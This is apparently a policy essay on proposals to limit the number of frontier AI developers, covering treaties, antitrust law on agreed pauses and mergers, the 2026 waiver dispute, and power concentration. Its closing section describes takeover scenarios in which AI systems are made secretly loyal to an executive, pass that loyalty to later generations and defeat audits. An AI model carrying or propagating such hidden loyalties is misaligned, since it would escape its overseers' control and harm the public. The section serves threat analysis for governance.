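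The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes his draft treaty for an organisation modelled on Intelsat, founded by governments in 1964 to run a shared satellite network. He ranks political feasibility as the most important feature of the project and a monopoly on AGI development, at least a short one, as the second. Besides the usual hopes of more time for safety work and better security, he wants the developer to be able to refuse especially dangerous uses of AI.

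The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would allow a training run above 10²⁷ operations only if the organisation approved it and could verify that the resulting model would be unable to automate much of AI research.

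The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI, so some existing developers would continue as contractors. A newcomer could reach the frontier only by winning a contract or getting permission for its own training run. That would preserve a little competition, but for the favour of governments rather than customers, and the company that won the first contract would have an advantage in bidding for the next.

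The United States would have great influence over who got in. With 52% of the votes, it could carry any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, would need two thirds. The other eight founders would share 15%, so all nine together would have 67%, barely enough. The draft's list of major decisions does not include approving a training run outside the project, so the United States could apparently grant or refuse that permission by itself. MacAskill offers the entrenchment of American power as a reason for the United States to join.

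The treaty could not bind countries that stayed out, but it would give them a share of the profits and access to some of the models if they kept below the threshold and did not attack members. Countries that defied the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members. The threshold of 10²⁷ operations looks too high to keep followers away from the frontier, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro came within a year of the lead with roughly a hundredth of that. MacAskill anticipates something like this and would let the organisation change the threshold as algorithms improve.

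Unlike most of the other plans, this one has an end date. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat also began with interim agreements, which its members replaced in 1973. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions once they have had more time to think and AI to help them. It also argues that the first AGI project might become powerful enough to amount to a world government. Members would most need the time limit in that case, but it would also be least reliable then, because the organisation would no longer need their consent.

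MacAskill is tentative about all this. Forethought compares the international project with regulated private companies, listing the greater likelihood of a monopoly as the project's advantage and centralisation as its drawback. MacAskill has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to make AI systems do what people intend.

### One trainer and many sellers

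A participant in the online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper suggested a hybrid that would keep some of the market. A single project would do all the pre-training, the initial training in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data, and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It could also do any further training those two jobs required, including making AI agents to help with its own research, but nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products from them, sell access and check their safety in particular uses.

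Customers could still choose between sellers competing on price, quality and design. Starting such a company might even become easier than it is now, because a newcomer would not have to pay for pre-training. The project itself could not steer the technology towards its own products or spend the profits from them on lobbying.

But nobody would compete to build the underlying model. If the project worked slowly or made a mistake, every seller would share the delay or the flaw, and nobody in the countries concerned could try a different method at full scale.

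Competition between sellers would not guarantee low prices either. If the project spent $1 to serve a customer and charged sellers $5, even fierce competition could not bring the price much below $5. A regulator would have to set that fee and make the project supply every seller on equal terms.

It is also unclear how much of the race the hybrid would stop. Since 2024, much of developers' progress has come from training done after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to problems. If the law lets the sellers do unlimited post-training, they can race one another at that stage, but if it forbids post-training, they become little more than resellers. The participant who suggested the hybrid accepted that countries could continue to race one another, and that someone would still have to show that the project's power could be limited.

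The table covers the whole range of plans, with the FRONTIER Act in its July version.

| Plan | Whom it keeps out | Means | How long | Is a small number the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Its own promise | No end date | Yes |
| 2023 licences | Developers without a licence | Refusal or withdrawal by an agency | No end date | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of imminently dangerous models | Emergency orders | Up to 45 or 90 days, final orders renewable | No |
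| MONITOR Act | Developers without approval for a model | Approval before release | Until approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of blocked models, and perhaps followers | Safety standards and limits on growth | Depends on the standards and limits | No |
| Manhattan-style programme | Perhaps companies without contracts | Funding and priority for supplies | While supplies are scarce | No |
| MAGIC | Everyone outside the consortium | Global moratorium | Long term | Yes |
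| MacAskill's treaty | Anyone without permission for a very large training run | Treaty, access to chips, trade | Interim, to 2045 at the latest | Yes |
| One trainer, many sellers | Every other developer doing large-scale pre-training | Legal monopoly on pre-training | No end date | Yes, for pre-training only |

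## What competition law allows and forbids

A merger, a developer's promise to stop competing and a government licensing scheme can each leave one fewer developer at the frontier, but competition law treats them very differently, depending mainly on who decides. A legislature can usually limit the number of firms in a market, as New York City limits the number of taxis, but firms that agree on the same limit among themselves may be breaking the law, even if their reasons are good.

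Five cases show how far this rule of thumb holds: rivals warn each other of threats, rivals agree to wait before training stronger models, a coalition reserves a benefit for its members, two frontier developers merge for safety reasons, and a legislature licenses only a few developers.

### The basic rules

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

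Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that decides on its own to wait a year doesn't violate it, even if it hopes that others will do the same. If there is an agreement, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers are among those who can sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. A federal administration that supports the agreement can hold back its own lawyers, but it can't stop states or customers from suing.

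The EU equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. Fines for violations can reach 10% of their worldwide turnover.

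### Rivals warn each other of threats

Suppose Google discovers that someone is using thousands of accounts to distil its model, which means training a copy on the model's answers, and sends the account details to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is probably legal under both US and European law, because no company has promised to sell less or charge more, and each decides for itself how to respond. The legal risk rises if the messages also include prices or launch dates, or if the companies agree on a joint response.

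Companies have nevertheless been cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said members had carefully discussed how to identify distillation, but had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns.

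That caution is understandable, because if a company's lawyer approves a warning, the public and the company's rivals get much of the benefit, while the company faces any lawsuit. But antitrust may also be a convenient excuse, and Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation too. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have tested only models already on the market because they feared regulators.

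### Rivals agree to wait

It would be much riskier for the three leading developers to agree not to train any model above a certain size for six months, because this looks like an agreement to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se.

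The companies could hope for the rule of reason instead. The Court applied it in *NCAA* because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules. That reason doesn't extend to a pause, since AI models can plainly exist without one.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethical code that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason is about an agreement's effect on competition, and that a defendant can't argue that competition itself is bad. It didn't decide whether the society was right about the danger.

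The Court also rejected the argument that products should be exempt from the Sherman Act because they can kill people. It said that many goods, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, are dangerous if badly made, and that exempting them all would practically repeal the Act.

Felstead sees some room to distinguish frontier AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who neither buy nor sell it. That argument might persuade a judge, but the 1978 opinion gives it little support. A more promising defence is to describe safety as a benefit to competition. If customers avoid AI agents because they can't tell which are safe, a common test could enlarge the market. This defence works for an agreement on testing but much less well for a pause, which leaves customers with the same products as before.

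The legal risk also depends on how an agreement is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That developer notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but high if they all sign a contract.

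In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Separate contracts also don't guarantee that the arrangement is legal. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

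Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also the best evidence that the companies have an agreement.

### What the carmakers did

A 1969 case helps explain why officials are suspicious when rivals cooperate on a public danger. The Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association over pollution-control devices. The companies had presented their joint research as a public service, but the Department alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing the devices, and to install them only on dates they all accepted. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

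In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement. Together with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, they had discussed the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. They told one another that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission had never punished a cartel that dealt only with technical development, not with prices or market shares.

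In both cases the companies held back a remedy, whereas developers who agreed to pause would be holding back the source of the danger. But the cases are a direct warning about agreed safety standards. If developers agree that everyone will run at least four tests, they have set a minimum. If they also agree that nobody will run a fifth or advertise doing so, they are doing much the same as the German carmakers did.

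The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including common quality standards for the fluid and joint work on the software that controls the dose. Rivals can therefore do a good deal together without breaking competition law.

European law is somewhat more open than American law to aims other than competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The court found that the rule restricted competition, but that the bar could reasonably think it necessary for lawyers' independence. It later applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport.

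A pause would probably not fit this line of cases. In December 2023 the court held that *Wouters* doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a promise not to develop better products may well have that object. The companies would then need the exemption in Article 101. A short pause tied to a specific danger might qualify, since consumers would share in the benefit of avoiding a disaster and companies would still compete to sell existing models. An open-ended pause would be much harder to defend as indispensable.

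### A coalition keeps a benefit for its members

In the third case, developers that accept strict safety rules share something valuable with each other, such as research or early access to chips, and withhold it from everyone else. Antitrust lawyers would call this a group boycott if it were meant to hurt outsiders, but clubs with membership rules are often legal.

Courts mainly consider how badly outsiders need the benefit and whether they can qualify for it. In 1945, the Supreme Court condemned the Associated Press, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, for letting members obstruct applications from papers that competed with them. Forty years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, it was more lenient towards a group of office-supply shops that had expelled a member from their joint buying scheme. It would condemn the expulsion outright only if the group had market power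 or controlled something competitors couldn't do without.

On this reasoning, a coalition could probably keep sensitive safety research from companies that might leak it, as long as any company with adequate security could join. Withholding chips would probably be harder to defend, because developers can't do without them. Nvidia can generally choose its own customers, but if the coalition's members get it to promise not to supply outsiders, a court can examine that promise as an agreement.

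Competition law also poses a problem for a coalition that investigates and punishes rule-breakers. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a boycott by dress designers against shops that sold copies of their designs, objecting that the designers had set up a kind of private government with its own laws and courts.

The same concern applies to private safety standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a manufacturer wanted the National Electrical Code to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A private association wrote the code, and many state and local governments adopted it as law. Makers of steel pipe argued that plastic was a fire hazard. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and won by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law tripled.

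The steel company told the Supreme Court that it had only been trying to influence legislation, and that the law protects such attempts. The Court disagreed, because a private association whose members have a financial stake in the result is not a legislature. It added that private standards can be good for competition if the procedure for setting them prevents interested members from biasing the standards.

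This matters for any future safety standard for frontier models. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum's members wrote tests that suited their own methods, and governments then adopted those tests, a newcomer would be in the same position as the plastic-pipe maker.

### Two developers merge for safety's sake

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers and acquisitions that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the government doesn't have to wait for harm or prove it with certainty. Companies must report large deals in advance and wait before completing them.

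The leading case is *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge, which would have given them at least 30% of the area's banking business and raised the share of the top two banks from 44% to 59%. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume such a merger is illegal unless the companies show it won't harm competition.

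In United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963), the merging banks argued that Philadelphia needed a bank large enough to compete with New York's. The Supreme Court replied that more competition in one market doesn't excuse less in another. It also refused to approve a harmful merger because of its wider social or economic benefits, since Congress had already chosen to protect competition. A plan to merge two American AI developers so that they can beat China, or have time for safety work, would face both objections.

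In their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If two of eight equal-sized developers merged, the total would rise from 1,250 to about 1,560, which is below the threshold. If two of seven merged, it would rise from about 1,430 to 1,840, which is above it. So the presumption could apply well before the market was down to three or four developers, although real companies are unequal in size and a court would first have to define the market.

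The failing-firm defence can permit an otherwise unlawful merger when a company is about to fail and no other available buyer would harm competition less. It might let a leading developer buy a bankrupt one, but it wouldn't help two profitable developers that wanted to merge because they were worried about safety.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead doesn't avoid these rules. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to being helped. The two competitors would then have an agreement that one of them will leave the market.

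Soon after the Philadelphia decision, Congress passed the Bank Merger Act of 1966, which allowed regulators to approve a bank merger that harmed competition if its benefits to the community clearly outweighed the harm. Congress could do the same for AI developers. The EU's merger rules have no similar exception for safety. Member states can restrict a merger to protect public security, but they can't approve one that the Commission has prohibited.

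### A legislature licenses only a few

The clearest support for the rule of thumb is *Parker v. Brown* (1943). In the 1940s California limited how much of their crop raisin growers could sell freely, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court assumed that the growers would have broken the law if they had arranged this by private agreement. But the state had imposed the limit, and the Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to a state acting as a government.

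Congress has even more freedom, because it can change the Sherman Act. If it passed a law allowing only three companies to train frontier models, competitors could challenge the law on constitutional grounds but not under antitrust law.

Companies may also lobby together for such a law. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't forbid this, even though the campaign was misleading and meant to damage competitors. So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could jointly lobby Congress to license only them, but a private contract among them to keep everyone else out would be illegal.

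But an official's approval alone does not give companies this protection. The banking regulator had approved the Philadelphia merger, but the Supreme Court still blocked it. In 1940 the Court had also rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and tolerated their scheme to raise petrol prices. An AI developer that agreed to a pause because someone at the White House had encouraged it would therefore take a considerable risk.

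A state also can't shield an industry from federal antitrust law just by letting it regulate itself. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no antitrust immunity because the state wasn't actively supervising it. If California created a board of AI developers to license other AI developers, state officials would have to review the board's decisions for it to be immune.

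The EU similarly excuses companies when a law leaves them no choice, but not when a government merely encourages them to make an illegal agreement.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

These rules became a practical problem in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

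Altman responded quickly, promising that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also told Fortune that companies should put egos and competition aside, and hinted at a joint plan (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He then announced that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). Stan reports that Altman didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption either.

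The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety. They had been doing so for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

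Stan explains that their evidence consists entirely of executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They use the request for a waiver to show that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait to show that the companies went ahead anyway. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they hardly need to, because sincerity isn't a defence under *Professional Engineers*.

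The plaintiffs will probably have the most trouble establishing that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just that competitors behaved alike. Executives can publicly say that AI should slow down without promising each other anything, and the law protects them when they ask the government for rules. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay a model. The plaintiffs would also have to show what the delay cost them, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been.

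The suit may discourage companies from asking for a waiver. *Noerr* shields them from liability for the request, but a judge can still admit lobbying as evidence of a company's intent, so a cautious lawyer might advise against asking in public.

Officials also showed the companies little sympathy. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned their sincerity in seeking both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached both Congress and regulators, and described the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and suggest another way to organise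 safety talks.

A company can want both regulation and an exemption without contradiction, since it might want to coordinate until regulation arrives. But Ferguson's suspicion is also reasonable, since the same companies would profit if the exemption protected them from competition.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the experts, doesn't name them and gives no numbers, so their answers can't be treated as a poll.

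One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all, and that allowing them to do so would invite arguments for weighing many other social goals. A third opposed an exemption because they thought the right solution was to regulate AI developers in advance. The only quoted expert who was open to an exemption feared that without one, explicit coordination would become a slippery slope.

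Amodei's follow-up essay of the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation and voluntary actions by Anthropic. Lobbying for legislation and acting alone carry the least antitrust risk, because competition law allows companies to do both.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress had been considering an exemption before Amodei asked for one. In June Representative Bob Latta proposed one in the House *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

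The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has two exemptions. The first covers companies that share information or help each other against listed dangers, including theft by China and other hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer control. The second covers agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those dangers, and would allow the kind of pause that section 1 probably forbids. This goes well beyond the bill's official purpose, as recorded in FYI's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), which mentions only sharing information about risks.

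The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) expects companies to coordinate through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI. In Just Security's example of such coordination, several American companies have similar new models and want to release them only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese developers can't distil them. If one company releases its model to everybody, the others' restraint achieves little, so each needs to know that the rest will wait.

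The conditions are fairly strict. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a delay. If someone sued them, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than security was insubstantial. Proving this could be difficult for a company that was behind its rivals and stood to gain from a pause.

But the bill is looser in other respects. The companies would have to give notice of a delay but wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no maximum length. The government would have to keep the notice secret. If the companies met their burden of proof, the Justice Department could stop them only by showing that the delay was likely to increase the security risks overall. Showing that it harmed competition wouldn't be enough.

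The bill may also have a drafting gap. A public summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal. In the bill itself, the clause prohibiting them refers only to the exemption for sharing information. A court might reach the same result for agreed delays because the bill requires them to be exclusively for security. But as written, the clause wouldn't apply if companies agreed to withhold a model from every developer outside their group and called it a security measure.

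An article in Just Security argues that only a statute can give companies enough certainty. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies were still nervous because the statement didn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. The writers aren't neutral, since their Law Reform Institute supports the bill and advised its sponsors. The 2015 law is also a better precedent for one half of the bill than the other, because it covered sharing information and giving help but didn't let competitors agree to delay their products.

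### Permission without a new exemption

Felstead wants a narrow path for cooperation on safety rather than a general exemption from antitrust law, and several of the proposals need no new exemption. The most modest proposal is to issue new guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked for comments on a replacement. Felstead would like the replacement to explain when cooperation on safety, perhaps even a pause, falls under the rule of reason. Ferguson, though suspicious of the companies, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

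Restoring the old text wouldn't be enough. It protected most collaborations from challenge if their members together had no more than 20% of the market, but the leading AI developers would surely exceed that share. The protection also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a specific plan, and it answers in a business review letter. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, though in March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about joint work on the pandemic within seven days. Companies should also have time to ask about a pause, since negotiating one would take longer than sending a warning. The more serious weakness is that a letter doesn't stop anyone else from suing, as the *Buist* plaintiffs have.

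The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project are liable only for actual losses, not triple that amount. Joint safety tests could qualify, but a pause could not, because the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

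Another possibility is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no alternative less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Participants then have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this procedure in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment. Congress designed it mainly to promote production, so a court might question using it to restrict production. But it could suit an agreement to protect models from theft, and it includes officials in the discussions, which Amodei also seems to want.

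| Measure | Could it cover an agreed pause? | Does it protect against private suits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | They could explain how the agencies would judge one | No |
| Business review letter | Yes, if the Justice Department is willing | No |
| Joint research act | No, unless Congress amends it | Partly, through single damages |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, if it serves national defence | Yes |
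| Schiff–Banks bill | Yes, after notice | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose |
| Law requiring developers to pause | No agreement needed | Yes, for what the law requires |

Felstead considers the last of these the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If a statute required every developer to stop when a model reached a dangerous level, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. The statute would also bind developers that would never have signed a voluntary agreement.

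A US waiver would have no force in the EU, so a pause that is legal in the United States could still lead to a fine in Europe. Constantin is nearly right that Europe has nobody to ask for an equivalent. The EU abolished advance approval in 2004, and companies must now judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. However, the Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions. In April 2020 it gave drug makers a comfort letter so that they could coordinate supplies of hospital medicines, and AI developers could ask for something similar.

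## The objection from concentrated power

A waiver or a licensing law could make it legal for a handful of people to control frontier AI, but it wouldn't make them trustworthy. Critics who worry about power concentration think that limiting the number of developers would leave fewer reckless companies, but that whoever ran the remaining ones might be able to escape the control of courts, voters and even armies.

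### How AI could replace a dictator's helpers

Nobody can overthrow a government alone. A general needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a president who wants to rule without a legislature needs civil servants, police and a population that keeps going to work. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the need for their cooperation.

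They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. If it used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, they estimate, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030. They describe three ways in which such AI could help a small group seize power:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Presidents who already command the army would have a respectable reason to ask for this.
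- A company's chief executive could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until one of them was running military equipment, without any other human knowing.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful models to themselves, and use them to hack the army's robots or to build weapons of their own.

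The plotters might need only part of the army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

Much of this is speculative. Most of the military routes depend on armies handing weapons over to machines. Armies have good reason to be careful about that, although Davidson and colleagues expect competition between countries to hurry them. Another route needs no robots and relies instead on the many legal powers that governments have but lack the staff to use. A president with a huge AI workforce could investigate every opponent for minor offences and replace any official who objected.

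### Why rival developers are a check

Rival developers can expose a plot, refuse to join it, compete with the plotters and defend other people against them.

Exposure is probably the most important. Only a developer with comparable models is likely to be able to find a well-hidden loyalty, and a competitor also has a commercial reason to publish what it finds. With only one project, outside auditors would be far behind it technically. Davidson and colleagues point out that the project couldn't reliably audit itself either, because the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty.

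Competition also narrows the gap between the models developers use and those available to everyone else. A company with rivals has to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, so courts, newspapers and opposition parties can buy models nearly as capable as the ones the company uses itself. A single project with no rivals would lose little by keeping its best models private.

Rival developers can protect others by supplying AI systems that monitor one another in sensitive places such as the army. For this to work, the systems must come from different developers, not just different manufacturers. If five companies make military robots but all use one project's AI to design them, that project could compromise all five. The hybrid plan with one trainer and many sellers has the same weakness, since a loyalty introduced in pre-training might reach every seller's customers.

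Developers' refusal to supply an AI system without safeguards is the weakest check on concentrated power, because a president who wants such a system needs only one willing supplier and is more likely to find one among ten developers than among three.

All these checks work badly if the rivals are far behind or can't see what the leader is doing. Once AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability. A secret loyalty might also start in a model that the company never sells, and tests like those OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025 would miss it. Rivalry would therefore be a much better check if the law also required developers to disclose what their internal models can do.

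### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

In their paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson narrowly oppose a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. The rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the US government, since a president can give one project far more attention than any one of several. They had seen no plan with strong enough safeguards, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring its safeguards once it was powerful.

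They also expect the benefits to be small, because governments could probably reduce racing and theft without a merger.

But they call the overall question very unclear and list seven ways they could be wrong. For example, regulation of several companies might fail, or someone might design a single project with reliable checks. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers didn't intend) below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates.

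That last number matters a great deal. Suppose merging developers into a single project would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Two people who agree about everything except the initial chance of catastrophe could then reach opposite conclusions. Someone who puts it at 10% should oppose the merger, which would lower it by only two points. Someone who puts it at 50% should support the merger, which would lower it by ten.

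Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is carried out. An accountable single project might be better than several badly regulated companies.

A single project would trouble some people even if its leaders behaved well. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, however kind that person is. The leaders' good behavior also might not last. People behave decently partly because they depend on others who would object if they didn't, and the leaders of an all-powerful project would depend on nobody. Such a project would also attract people who wanted power.

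### One, three or ten

Even if one developer is too few, ten are not necessarily better than three. That depends on how closely outsiders scrutinize the developers, how likely the developers are to collude against the public, and how easily they can capture the state.

Suppose each rival has an independent 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty in another developer's model. The chance that at least one rival finds it is 51% with three developers and 96% with ten, but zero with a sole developer, which has no rivals. The 30% is only an illustration, and the result for ten is too optimistic because developers a year behind may not have the tools to find anything, and developers that use the same methods may all miss the same thing.

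Having fewer developers makes it easier for their executives to agree on a safety test, which advocates of a small field count as an advantage. For the same reason, it also makes it easier for them to collude on prices or on which politicians to support.

Cooperation between the three leading developers has already attracted this suspicion. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to counter Chinese copying of their models. ProMarket warned that a defensive coalition of AI companies could become a front for a cartel. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Assefi, declined to discuss the arrangement but said it was something his office monitors, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

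A sole supplier can capture the state most easily, because a government that relies on it can't threaten to buy elsewhere. With three suppliers the threat is credible, but three companies with the same interests can still lobby as one. If they win a favour worth $9 billion, each gets $3 billion. Ten companies would get $900 million each, so each would have less reason to pay for lobbying and more reason to leave it to the others.

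| | One developer | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival finds a secret loyalty (illustrative) | 0% | 51% | 96% |
| Pairs that must trust each other in order to collude | None needed | 3 | 45 |
| Each company's share of a favour from the state | All of it | A third | A tenth |

Ten developers looks best on all three measures, but more developers also means more people in a position to try to seize power. If every developer's leader is equally likely to try, three developers will produce about three times as many attempts as one. The total danger then falls only if each attempt is less than a third as likely to succeed. That seems plausible, because each of the three faces two rivals of similar strength, while a sole developer faces none. Going from three developers to ten would reduce the danger only if the chance of success fell by more than another 70%. This is harder to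 believe, because with three developers, a leader who tries to seize power already faces two such rivals.

Having more frontier developers may also help people who don't run one. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay prompted by the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, expects comparable skills to reach competitors and eventually open models. A much smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment. Davidson and colleagues would share the most dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, the executive and the legislature, but not with the public.

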